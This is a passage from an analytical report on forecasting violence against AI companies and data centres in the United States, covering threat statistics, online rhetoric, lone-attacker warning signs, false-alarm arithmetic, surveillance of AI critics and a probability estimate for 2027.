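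McCabe's CSIS analysis of October 2026 uses history to examine how and why new terrorist causes emerge and what that suggests for violence over AI. Historical cases could test the idea that closed political channels lead to violence, but only if they include causes whose supporters lost every vote and stayed peaceful. Otherwise, almost any cause that turned violent will seem to confirm the idea, since people who resort to violence generally say that nothing else worked.

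### Threats and the shooting in Indianapolis

On 6 April 2026, somebody shot at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a councillor who had voted for a data centre in his district, the Miami Herald reports. The same article says that Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned over death threats. The dispute there was about a 1.4-gigawatt project for Stargate, the data centre programme of OpenAI and the software company Oracle. The sender of one message hoped that board members would die of Lyme disease.

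That message was cruel, but the sender was not announcing an attack. Counts of threats mix messages like this with statements of intent and with harassment that contains no specific threat. The counts are still worth testing because many people assume that threats rise before violence does.

The best American figures on threats come from the Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton University. *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials* (Midthun and Spear, 2026) cites its finding that threats and harassment against local elected officials were 14 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2023 and 74 per cent higher than in 2022. But total political violence fell in 2024 even as these threats rose, according to the initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2025).

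The national count of threats also gave no warning of the Indianapolis shooting at Gibson's house. The Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026) recorded 550 events in 2025, an average of 46 a month. The monthly count then fell from February to March 2026, with only 15 events recorded for March. An analyst who relied on that count would have lowered their estimate of the risk just before the shooting.

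Some of that fall may be due to late reporting. The March update added more than 30 events, but only 15 had happened in March, so about half were late additions to earlier months. Similarly, only 14 of the 40 events added in the December update had happened in December. The latest month will therefore tend to look quiet until the late reports arrive. Nobody could have acted on the March figures before the shooting either, because the update is dated 7 May, a month after it.

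Threats rose sharply in September 2025 after Charlie Kirk was shot. The Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats Against Local Officials Spike After Charlie Kirk Shooting* (2025) describes a wave of intimidation against teachers, journalists and officials over real or perceived criticism of Kirk. A forecaster who compared only monthly totals of threats and attacks would see both rise together and might mistake the threats for a warning sign.

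Kleinfeld reports that threats then dropped to the lowest level since the initiative began collecting data. The initiative cautioned her about those numbers because its surveys of officials still showed a high level of harassment. Slides from the Bridging Divides Initiative (2026), based on 13 rounds of those surveys and more than 6,500 responses, describe hostility as persistently high since 2022. Officials may have stopped reporting threats that they now regard as part of the job, which would reduce the number of recorded events even if they faced just as much hostility.

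Threats to members of Congress rose from 902 in 2016 to an estimated 14,000 in 2025, according to Capitol Police figures cited by the Milwaukee Independent. No count of American political violence shows a comparable rise in attacks, which would have increased more than fifteenfold if a fixed share of threats led to them.

A contested vote may be a more useful warning sign than a threat, because police know the date, place and names in advance and can arrange extra patrols without reading anyone's posts. The Soufan Center (2026) observed in May that some of the most threatening rhetoric appears around local decisions on new data centres, and the Indianapolis shooting fits that pattern. But American councils and boards vote on such projects all the time, and nearly all their members are unharmed. A vote can therefore help police decide where an inexpensive precaution might be worthwhile, but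 it hardly changes the national forecast.

### What people write online

On 5 November 2025 the Soufan Center warned that threats to sabotage AI data centres had "proliferated" online over the previous year and that "we may soon see them materialize offline". Its researchers read commentary on the construction of new data centres and found that calls to destroy the centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes. Many posts attacked company bosses by name, frequently Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

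The fire at Meudon came the same month as the warning but fits it poorly. The American posts were mostly about jobs, wealth and the cost of living, while the French cell wrote about surveillance and the war in Gaza. No one in the United States carried out an attack with a stated motive connected to data centres until five months later, and the target was a councillor's home, although the Soufan Center's own monitoring had found more violent rhetoric against data centres than against officials.

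The warning also included no count of threats, so it is impossible to tell how large the rise was or whether posts about data centres had simply become more common. If angry posts double because all posts on the subject double, the share of people making threats has not changed. By the Soufan Center's account, threats had been increasing for a year before the warning without a known attack on an American data centre. Thirteen months after the warning, there is still no known attack on one with an established anti-technology motive, although the Mesa case could change that. Because the sign was present the whole time, no one could have used it to identify which months were dangerous.

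The Soufan Center (2026) now has better data, having tracked threats and ordinary opposition, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026 through automated collection and manual searches. With weekly totals, researchers could check whether threats rose before the attacks of April 2026 or only after news of them. Two or three attacks in one year would be too few to settle the question, but a rise only afterwards would weaken the case for using online threats as a warning.

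In a May article, the Soufan Center made the more testable suggestion that local elections could become a "pressure cooker" for violence against candidates who support data centres. Kleinfeld found no jump in the mistreatment of candidates before the November elections and no major incidents during the weeks of early voting. The risk did not materialise in those elections, but the Center had said only that violence could happen, so its warning was not exactly wrong.

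Computer systems have had some success at forecasting other kinds of unrest from online data. EMBERS, which a team led from Virginia Tech built for the American intelligence agencies' research office, began forecasting civil unrest in Latin America in 2012, using tweets, news, blogs and economic data. It anticipated the rise and fall of the Brazilian protests of June 2013. But protests are frequent, which gives a system thousands of examples to learn from, and organisers have to advertise the time and place to draw a crowd, whereas an arsonist has good reason to keep them secret.

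The rarity of attacks would defeat even a very good system. Suppose that one flagged 90 per cent of the weeks with an attack on an American data centre and only 10 per cent of the quiet weeks, for a likelihood ratio of 9. At one attack every five years, it would flag about 26 quiet weeks for each attack:

chance that a flagged week has an attack = 0.9 / (0.9 + 25.9) = 3.4 per cent

That is nine times the usual weekly risk, so an operator might sensibly check cameras and fences in those weeks. But a warning of imminent attack each time would be wrong 29 times out of 30.

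### Calls to act and recent attacks

A call to act is more informative when it specifies a target and a time and comes from people with a record of carrying out attacks. The anarchist call "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla" met most of these criteria, and it left time to protect the dealerships. Anonymous posts that urge people to destroy data centres have only a vague target, with no specified time and no known record of attacks by their authors.

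Nobody knows how often such calls are not followed by attacks, because researchers notice the ones that preceded fires. To find out, researchers would have to collect every call on the same blogs over several years and check what happened in the three months after each one. If one call in four were followed by attacks, compared with one in 12 similar periods without a call, the likelihood ratio would be well above 3, high enough to matter. A broader collection would include the graffito "burn the data centers" at Mila in September 2026. The incident record shows no fire at a Canadian data centre since.

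The other plausibly useful sign is a well-publicised attack that others could easily copy. If attacks are self-exciting, each one raises the risk of another for days or weeks. That leaves very little time to respond, although a company can tighten its security within hours of a news report. The sign also doesn't help predict slower imitation, and the firebombing of Sam Altman's home may have been an example of that.

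Expectations that an attack will be imitated can be badly wrong, as they were after the murder of Charlie Kirk. Threats surged, but no wave of reprisals or copycat attacks followed. Kleinfeld and others who study violence had feared a tipping point at which violence would spread from disturbed individuals to the general population. She writes that copycat killings are common after a major attack, and revenge also seemed likely. She considers several explanations for why the violence did not spread, including that would-be attackers on the right were content with the government they had, and finds most of them inadequate. Her best guess is that Americans saw how bad things could get and drew back.

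## Warning signs in individuals and the cost of false alarms

Police officers and company guards, unlike national forecasters, must consider who might attack so that they can decide which of many angry people deserve a closer look. Studies of attackers offer some help, since many people who attack alone reveal something beforehand, but far more people reveal the same things and never attack anyone.

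### Leakage, fixation and TRAP-18

Leakage occurs when an attacker tells a third party, before the attack, that he intends to do harm. The listener can be a brother, a colleague, a stranger on a forum or, more recently, a chatbot. Threat assessors distinguish leakage, such as telling a friend about a plan to burn down a data centre, from a direct threat to the target or the police, such as an email to the data centre's operator. An attacker who wants to succeed has good reason not to warn the target, but may still want a friend to understand or admire the attack.

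Fixation is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause that begins to damage the rest of someone's life. A campaigner who spends every evening fighting a planned data centre is not fixated in this sense if she keeps her job and friends. An assessor therefore needs to know how a person lived a year ago, which angry posts rarely show.

Both signs appear in TRAP-18, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, which the American forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed. It is a form of structured professional judgement. The assessor works through a fixed list of 18 signs, records the evidence for each and then decides what to do. The list does not produce a probability. It has two parts:

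- Eight warning behaviours that may appear shortly before an attack: planning or preparation, fixation, identification with earlier attackers or warriors, a first act of violence unrelated to the plan, a burst of activity, leakage, a belief that violence is the last resort, and a direct threat.
- Ten longer-term characteristics: a personal grievance joined to moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure to join an extremist group, dependence on an online community, thwarted career goals, changes in thinking and emotion, the lack of an intimate relationship, mental disorder, inventiveness, and a history of criminal violence.

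The protocol calls for active management of a case, which might mean an interview, treatment or an arrest, if the person shows even one warning behaviour. If only longer-term characteristics are present, it calls for monitoring. This is sensible advice for someone who has already been reported, but it would fail as a way of searching a population, because millions of people have a grievance, a stalled career and a circle of online friends.

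### What studies of lone attackers found

*Bombing Alone* (2014), by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, did more than any other study to establish the importance of leakage. They collected public information on 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist acts alone. In 64 per cent of cases, the person had told family or friends that they intended to engage in terrorism. In about four out of five cases, other people knew about the grievance or the extremist beliefs behind the plan.

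The FBI's *Lone Offender* (2019) examined 52 attackers who struck in the United States between 1972 and 2015. It found no common demographic profile, except that all were men, and concluded that relatives, friends or even strangers had typically been in a position to notice worrying behaviour. But noticing that a man has become angry and withdrawn is much easier than knowing that he will attack.

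Neither study had a comparison group of similar people who did not attack, so the 64 per cent is only the numerator of a likelihood ratio, and the denominator is unknown. If 1 per cent of equally aggrieved but harmless people also tell a friend that they intend an attack, leakage is 64 times as common among attackers. If 10 per cent do so, perhaps as a joke or in a rage, it is only about six times as common.

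The 64 per cent is uncertain too. People who talk about their plans are easier to catch, so including foiled plotters probably raises the share. Relatives may also remember a vague remark as a clear warning once they know what happened. On the other hand, reporters miss many conversations, and a relative who heard a plan and kept quiet has good reason not to mention it.

In 2016, Meloy and Gill applied TRAP-18 to 111 lone attackers and plotters. Seventy per cent showed at least half of its 18 warning signs. Those who succeeded were more fixated than those whom police stopped, but were less likely to have shown signs of planning and preparation. This would be expected if police mainly catch people who prepare visibly, so the best-documented signs may come disproportionately from the attackers who are easiest to stop.

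A later study by Meloy and colleagues compared 33 attackers with 23 other people whom the authorities had investigated as security concerns. Some warning behaviours, including preparation and a sense of last resort, were more common among the attackers. Having a comparison group makes this better evidence, although the study covers only 56 people. Because everyone in the comparison group had already alarmed somebody enough to prompt an investigation, the result is weak evidence of how TRAP-18 would perform on ordinary people who post angrily about AI.

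### Kaczynski and the 2021 data centre plot

Theodore Kaczynski's family knew for years that he hated modern technology. He had set out his views in letters and a 1971 essay. But there is no sign that he told his relatives about the bombs, and he wrote to newspapers only under the initials of an invented group. An assessor who met him in 1990 would have found a grievance, an ideology and extreme isolation, but he was preparing his attacks in a cabin that nobody visited.

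The break in the Kaczynski case came after newspapers published his manifesto in September 1995. His brother David and David's wife, Linda Patrik, recognised his ideas and turns of phrase, and David's lawyer approached the FBI. According to the FBI, thousands of people suggested suspects after the manifesto appeared, and all but a few must have named the wrong man. Kaczynski had recorded his crimes in journals that make his intentions look obvious in retrospect, but agents found them only after his arrest in April 1996, so they could not have warned anyone.

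The Texan who plotted to attack an Amazon data centre in Virginia wrote on a militia forum in January 2021 that he was planning a dangerous "experiment". When another user asked what outcome he wanted, he answered "death". A member of the public reported the posts to the FBI. He later told an informant that he wanted to attack Amazon's data centres to disable much of the internet. After his arrest, agents found notes at his home about the planned attack.

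This is the clearest success for leakage as a warning sign among the cases here. The first posts apparently named neither Amazon nor a data centre, so an automated search for threats against data centres would have missed them, but a human reader understood that something was wrong. The undercover operation then tested whether the man would take the next step, which his posts alone could not have shown. The weakness of such an operation is that nobody can know how far he would have got without a supposed supplier of explosives.

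### Daniel Moreno-Gama

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, is accused of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026 and then going to OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he told guards there that he wanted to burn the building and kill everyone inside. The case has not come to trial.

Part of his alleged path was visible online beforehand. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes how he went from an interest in AI safety to believing that AI threatened human existence, and finally to approving of martyrdom for the cause. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, and he posted regularly on its Discord chat server. The group has distanced itself from the attack and from violence. Lubrano reports that he had also called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives.

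These items differ greatly in value as warning signs. Many people who work on AI safety think that AI could cause human extinction, and joining a group that campaigns lawfully for a pause is a normal response to that view. The remark about "Luigi'ing" is much closer to leakage because it refers to a killing, but it was also a common joke after the murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Analysts saw the progression that the Soufan Center describes when they read the posts together after the attack. To see it beforehand, someone would have had to be following this one young man among all those who wrote similar things.

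Other evidence emerged only at the arrest or later. Police say the suspect was carrying a document that listed the names and addresses of AI executives. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, two days after the fire, a housekeeper found a gun in a hotel room registered to him. Police were also looking for a young woman who had called the hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him, and thought she might have been helping him. The call could matter, but a request for a late checkout looks suspicious only because of the attack that followed.

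The hotel records show that he checked in on 6 April, the day somebody fired at the councillor's house in Indianapolis shortly after midnight. If he was the attacker, he probably set out for San Francisco before he could have heard of that shooting, which makes it even less likely that one attack inspired the other.

He has pleaded not guilty in the state case to attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), a judge on 8 July set his preliminary hearing for 19 August. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution). Maxwell reported in June that his lawyers were seeking diversion, but in July his public defender said they were not pursuing it for the time being. She also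 said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack.

If she is right, a sudden change in his mental state may have been a more important sign than his opinions about AI, and his family or a doctor would have been more likely to notice it than anyone reading Discord. The alleged motive could still be political if he was psychotic, but his case would be a poor guide to the other members of the group he joined, most of whom share his opinions but are not psychotic.

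### The Rome suspect

The Rome suspect, whom police accuse of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski, had about 200,000 followers online. No attack took place, and followers generally cannot see preparations for one.

A large audience makes a person easy to find but is not a sign of danger. Most people who want attention online are content once they get it. Treating the followers as suspects would also be a mistake, since people follow an account out of curiosity or dislike as well as agreement. If police screened an account's 200,000 followers with a test that wrongly flagged one harmless person in 100, they would have about 2,000 people to investigate, and there might be no attackers among them.

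Police intervened before an attack could happen in both the Rome case and the 2021 plot, so neither can show that a warning sign predicted an attack. The Texan behind the 2021 plot admitted it, so it is reasonable to count his case as a correct warning. The Rome case should count as unknown until a court has tested the evidence.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A false positive is a person or situation that is flagged as dangerous but leads to no attack. The following invented figures illustrate how quickly false positives accumulate when attackers are rare.

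Suppose that a million people post hostile messages about AI and that five of them will attack somebody or something. A test catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else:

attackers found = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

false alarms = 999,995 × 0.01 = about 10,000

false alarms for each attacker found = 10,000 / 4.5 = about 2,200

The test correctly clears 99 per cent of harmless people, yet more than 99.9 per cent of those it flags are harmless, because the starting odds that someone is dangerous are only about one in 200,000. The test's likelihood ratio is 90, far better than any public warning sign is likely to achieve, but multiplying the starting odds by 90 only raises them to about one in 2,200.

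If an officer spent ten hours on each flagged person, the 10,000 false alarms would take 100,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 60 officers. An officer who had closed 500 of these cases without finding anything would also be tempted to close the next one quickly, even though that person might be the attacker.

The same test works far better on a smaller group of people whom somebody has reason to worry about. Suppose three of the five attackers tell a friend, which is close to the 64 per cent in *Bombing Alone*, and every friend reports it. Suppose police also receive 997 reports about harmless people.

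| Group tested | Attackers in the group | Attackers found | False alarms | False alarms per attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million hostile posters | 5 | 4.5 | 10,000 | 2,200 |
| The same, with a test ten times better at clearing harmless people | 5 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 1,000 people reported by friends or relatives | 3 | 2.7 | 10 | 4 |

The workload in the last row is manageable because friends and relatives have already done most of the screening. But relying on their reports misses the two attackers who told nobody. In practice it would miss more, because people hesitate to report someone they love, especially if they expect armed officers instead of help.

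A second test could also reduce the false alarms from a search of all million posters. If it was as good as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 100 false alarms and four attackers would remain, or 25 false alarms per attacker. But two tests based on the same angry posts would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should use different information, such as whether the person has travelled to the target or acquired a weapon. The Counter Extremism Project similarly advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action, and warns that dismissing every hostile comment as empty talk would also carry risks.

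### Machines that claim to predict extremism

Software can read a million people's posts, which no police force could do by hand. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025), by Lane, Holmes and colleagues at the British defence company QinetiQ, proposes using such software to alert analysts when somebody seems likely to become involved in extremism or terrorism.

Researchers tested whether software could recognise terrorist statements, using 839 quotations by 48 people from Wikiquote, a public collection. The speakers were terrorists, extremists, politicians and Muslim campaigners against violence. Three members of the team read the quotations without names and classed 681 as centrist, 130 as extremist and 28 as terrorist. One program turned each quotation into a list of 512 numbers that represented its meaning, and a second learned to tell the classes apart. The second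 program recognised 97 per cent of the terrorist quotations and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the others.

Even in this small collection, most of the flags were wrong. The system flagged about 27 of the 28 terrorist quotations (97 per cent) and about 41 of the other 811 (5 per cent), so some 60 per cent of the quotations it flagged were not terrorist. Among a million people who each posted one statement, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms. If all five attackers posted something that sounded like terrorism, that would be 10,000 false alarms for each attacker found.

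The true figure would be worse, because terrorists spend much of their time talking about other things. Only a quarter of the terrorists' quotations in the collection belonged to the terrorist class. If one takes a random statement from each attacker, the system would flag about 28 per cent of them:

0.25 × 0.97 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.28

It would then find between one and two of the five attackers, with about 36,000 false alarms for each one found. Reading more posts by each person would catch more attackers, but it would also create more chances to flag everybody else by mistake. Lane and colleagues try to limit these mistakes by tracking a person's statements over time, so that one odd remark is not enough to flag someone.

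A more basic objection is that the 97 per cent measures how often the software agreed with three colleagues about whether a sentence sounded like terrorism, not how well it predicted violence. When the team tracked Osama bin Laden's quotations, the software classed his early statements as extremist and the more terrorist ones came in the years after 2001, when he had already organised the attacks of 11 September. The politicians who stood in for the general public were also an easy comparison, because they seldom post the angry jokes that some members of the public do.

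Current language models would probably interpret such posts, including the jokes, much more accurately than the software in this test, which should reduce false alarms. But a system that caught 90 per cent of attackers could wrongly flag no more than one harmless person in about 220,000 if it were to raise only one false alarm for each attacker found. A post may not contain enough information for that level of accuracy, since the writer may not yet have decided to attack. Confirming the 90 per cent rate would also require testing the system on many more than five attackers.

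### What police have written about opponents of technology

Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* summarises unpublished police and homeland security reports that WIRED obtained. The reports cover a very wide range of people. They include the prosecution of a person accused of leading a group with radical ideas about AI and alleged ties to several killings, but they also show that fusion centres have tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complain about data centres. A New York police intelligence report predicts that disorder from AI over the next five years "may fuel large-scale protests" that turn into unrest and violent extremism.

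According to WIRED, the label "anti-tech violent extremism" does not appear in any public FBI or Department of Homeland Security report on domestic extremism. Putting killings and budget meetings under one label threatens free speech, and it is also poor statistics because the chance of violence differs enormously between them. An officer who knows only that a person falls into the category has learned almost nothing about that person's risk of violence.

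The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the city's fusion centre issued a bulletin in late 2025 calling violent extremists "likely interested in targeting" data centres. The bulletin relied on posts by unidentified users, supposedly from the area, who talked of sabotaging or burning down the buildings. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, add that the examples included a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. The centre acknowledged in the bulletin that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in Philadelphia.

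The bulletin's admission that it lacked information should have changed its conclusion. Without a plan, a named target or an identified suspect, the evidence supports only the claim that some people online intensely dislike data centres. The phrase "likely interested" cannot be scored, because no event could prove it wrong. The bulletin also treated "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected speech and protest, as an indicator of risk from extremists.

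Officials have defended this work. *Cops Are Spying on People Who Criticize AI Data Centers Online* quotes the Philadelphia centre as saying that it respects lawful opinion and protest and that fusion centres exist to help others understand emerging threats. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. This defence has some merit. Somebody fired 13 shots at a councillor's house over a data centre, and the public would rightly question police who had ignored a clear warning.

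Civil libertarians object that the reports go well beyond such warnings. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that he was troubled by the association of AI sceptics with terrorists. *Anti-Tech Extremism Worries the Same Federal Government That's Been Fueling Anti-Tech Extremism*, a column in Reason, accepts that hostility to AI could lead to some vandalism or violence, but argues that the extremist label gives the authorities cover to watch peaceful critics. It quotes WIRED, which found that a report from a Northern Virginia intelligence centre showed "monitoring of constitutionally protected events", including Tesla Takedown protests.

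Police could answer that attacks on Tesla accompanied those protests in 2025. The attacks are a stronger reason to guard dealerships than to record who attends a lawful demonstration, since an arsonist who hopes to escape has no need to be seen at one. The official replies also describe what police intend, but the objection is about what happens to the people in the files. A harmless person may never learn that a fusion centre has sent his post to agencies across the country, and so may have no chance to correct the mistake.

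The political setting makes the objection more serious. In September 2026 the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, may have to notify the government or face prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, interprets this as aimed at opponents of AI, because two days earlier President Trump had begun to blame China for their campaign. The warning named no particular protests, so this is an inference from the timing. Even so, a file that an analyst opened to prevent arson could later be used for another purpose.

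### Anthropic's monitoring of threats and activism

AI companies run their own monitoring and have had frightening incidents. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into the lobby of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that he showed a guard an envelope bearing an executive's name and said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. In the same month, another man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees.

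The company has told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. It has also reported threats to police departments around the country. Its security staff have said they aim to move from reacting to incidents towards predicting and preventing them.

Boguslaw, writing in The American Prospect, calls this a "pre-crime" approach and argues that it is surveillance of dissent. His strongest evidence is an Anthropic job advertisement for an intelligence specialist who would investigate threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and the targeting of AI firms by foreign states. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The advertisement shows that the company treats activism as a subject for its threat analysts, but not how many activists they follow or whether they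 distinguish a planned march from a planned attack.

Boguslaw describes two incidents that show how much the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. In the first, a monitoring service told Anthropic that organisers had brought forward a protest near a meeting that one of the company's executives was attending. Guards took the executive out by another route and through a hotel's service entrance. If the protest posed no danger, the mistake caused only a short detour.

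In the second case, Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police because he told Claude he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. A statement that names a target and mentions a weapon is leakage on its face, and passing it on was defensible. But a report of an armed man can bring armed police to his home, so a false alarm could end in someone's death.

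According to the Standard, Anthropic then declined to show police the messages, citing company policy. Boguslaw criticises the company both for reporting the man and for withholding the evidence. Withholding the messages protected the user's privacy, but officers needed to see them to judge whether he was joking. If a company considers a message dangerous enough to report, it would be better to disclose that message and keep the rest of the conversation private.

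The Wall Street Journal also reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents reported to police. Without knowing how many people the company was tracking, we can't tell how well its list predicted incidents. A list of 50 people would be useful if four of them later caused incidents, but four out of 5,000 may be little better than chance. The company is also more likely to notice and report an incident involving someone it is already watching, which would make the list look more predictive than it is.

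### Whether surveillance can create extremists

Several researchers argue that heavy surveillance of lawful critics would produce some of the violence it is meant to prevent. The Counter Extremism Project, citing Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, warns that treating lawful opposition as a security threat may strengthen the belief that peaceful channels are closed. Abrams similarly argues that wider surveillance would confirm what opponents of technology already believe about governments and technology companies. For example, someone who thinks that the state and a "techno-elite" are building a prison would see a police file on a planning objection as good evidence for that belief.

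The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect for opponents of AI. The invented example above shows roughly how large it would have to be to cancel out the benefit of surveillance. The test found 4.5 attackers and wrongly flagged 10,000 people. Assuming police stopped all the attackers they found, surveillance would cause as many attacks as it prevented if it made one in every 2,200 wrongly flagged people violent. Their original risk was about one in 200,000, so it would have to rise 90-fold. That seems unlikely if police only read some posts and closed the file, but less so if they raided homes or got people fired.

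The effect on people whom the police never flag may matter more, because there are so many of them. If news of the surveillance angered all million posters, a rise in their average risk from five to 9.5 in a million would be enough to cancel the benefit. No survey could detect a rise that small. Surveillance might also deter some people, so even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

Neither side of this argument has good data, but people who are wrongly watched are harmed whichever side is right. Sledge and Biddle recount that in 2010, before the dispute over AI, Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of gas drilling. Members of those groups had a legitimate complaint whether or not the reports made any of them more extreme.

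Abrams recommends that intelligence agencies concentrate on signs of violent intent and mobilisation, and that governments respond to the public's complaints through regulation. The false-alarm arithmetic supports the first recommendation, because people flagged for a reported plan are much more likely to be dangerous than people flagged for an opinion. Police forces and companies could help measure this difference by publishing how many people they flagged, how many they investigated and how many turned out to be harmless, without naming anybody.

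## Combining the evidence into a forecast and scoring it

The 2027 question is whether a fire, shooting or explosion with a documented anti-technology motive will hit an American data centre, or equipment supplying one, during 2027. Past attacks give a base rate of between 7 and 46 per cent, with a midpoint of about 20 per cent. A forecaster has to decide whether the growth in data centres, a current wave of attacks or any warning sign justifies moving away from 20 per cent.

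### From a base rate to a forecast

Correcting for exposure makes little difference to the forecast. With the invented figures used earlier, a full correction for the growth in data centres would raise the midpoint from 20 to 23 per cent. But the extra weight on 2025 and 2026 already accounts for some of that growth, so the forecast stays at 20 per cent.

The last attack on an AI organisation in the incident table was the window-smashing at Mila in September 2026. Its effect should have faded by December, so there is no reason to adjust for a wave either.

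Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for the remaining evidence, the warning signs, so the three below are guesses. Stating them lets other people replace them with better estimates.

- Attacks on people: the April 2026 attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco are not in the base rate, because they hit homes. They suggest that some Americans will use violence over AI or data centres. If such attacks came before 60 per cent of years with a qualifying attack and 40 per cent of years without one, the ratio would be 1.5. A much higher ratio would be hard to defend, since both attackers chose a person's home over a data centre.
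- Local ballots: the votes against data centres in November 2026 slightly lower the chance of an attack by an angry resident, so a ratio of 0.9 seems reasonable.
- Online threats and public fear: both were present throughout 2026, in dangerous weeks and quiet ones, so the ratio is 1.

A 20 per cent chance equals odds of 0.25, and multiplying by the three ratios gives:

0.25 × 1.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.34

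0.34 / 1.34 = 25 per cent

The forecast for the 2027 question is therefore 25 per cent. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

| Changed assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The warning signs carry no information | 20% |
| Full correction for the growth in data centres | 29% |
| Base rate from 2021–2026 only | 16% |
| Base rate from 2025–2026 only | 33% |
| The Mesa case does not qualify | 16% |
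| The Mesa case qualifies | 40% |
| A ratio of 3 for the April attacks | 40% |
| A one-in-ten chance of a group as active as the Animal and Earth Liberation Fronts | 32% |

A reasonable range is 10 to 45 per cent. This is a judgement, not a statistical interval, because it depends on guessed ratios. The estimate could be as low as 6 per cent if the lowest assumptions are combined, or as high as 70 per cent if the highest are.

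The Mesa trial in March 2027 could raise the forecast to 40 per cent if the case qualifies, or lower it to 16 per cent if it does not. The case has a one-in-three chance of qualifying, so the expected forecast after the trial is 24 per cent, almost the same as the present forecast. The two should be close, because a forecaster who expects new evidence to raise the forecast on average should raise it now.

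The 25 per cent covers only attacks with a documented motive. If half of all anti-technology attacks on data centres leave the required evidence, the chance of at least one such attack, documented or not, is about 44 per cent. The larger figure is more useful to an owner worried about fire.

### Linked signs

Polls, angry posts, opposition groups and threats to officials all partly measure the same hostility to AI. If a forecaster gives each of the four a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplies them, the combined ratio is about 5, which raises a 20 per cent chance to 56 per cent. But if the four always rose and fell together, the last three would add no information to the first, so the combined ratio would still be 1.5 and the forecast would be 27 per cent.

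A forecaster can avoid this by estimating each new ratio only from cases that already show the earlier signs. For example, if threats against officials have risen, the forecaster would look only at past cases where threats had also risen, and compare how often angry posts rose before attacks with how often they rose before quiet periods. With so few attacks, these estimates are also guesswork, but they usually bring the later ratios closer to 1.

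A sign can also repeat information already in the base rate. The base rate gives the last two years extra weight because hostility to data centres has grown, so a separate ratio for growing hostility would count it again. For the same reason, the 32 per cent in the last row of the table is probably too high. The April attacks raised the forecast partly because they make an organised campaign more plausible, and that row counts the campaign a second time.

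### Experts and trained forecasters

Experts on extremism know the groups and the history, but they seldom give probabilities, so nobody can score warnings such as those from RANE and GNET.

Experts' numerical forecasts may need correcting. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, compares predictions about American politics from experts, the forecasting site Metaculus and three AI systems in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It also publishes a version of the expert forecasts adjusted for pessimism. Specialists in terrorism may have a similar bias, because their work focuses on cases that turned violent. The comparison also shows how hard it is to test forecasters fairly when they make their predictions at different times. One AI system made its forecasts on 16 June, the experts had until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures date from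 11 August, when more was known.

Trained forecasters have a better record, though mostly on other subjects. In *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, Karvetski reports that a panel of "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, beat the betting site Polymarket on central bank decisions. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the panel's forecasts. The larger problem is the result's relevance, because central banks, unlike arsonists, announce the dates of their decisions and usually signal the outcome.

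Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, publishes weekly probabilities with ranges, the right format for this subject. In April 2026, its forecasters put the probability of a cyber-attack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year at 14 per cent, with a range of 5 to 25 per cent (Sempere, 2026). In its 13 April issue, Sentinel reported the firebombing of Sam Altman's home and the second incident there, but gave no probability of further attacks.

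In March 2026, users of the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave a 37 per cent chance that a complex coordinated terrorist attack would kill at least five people in the United States by the end of the year. Their forecast had risen 15.5 percentage points in a month. If such attacks had happened at the rate this forecast implies, the country would have had about 14 since 2001, far more than it did. The United States was at war with Iran when they made the forecast, which was a good reason to go above the historical rate, but 37 per cent still looks much too high.

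### Prediction markets

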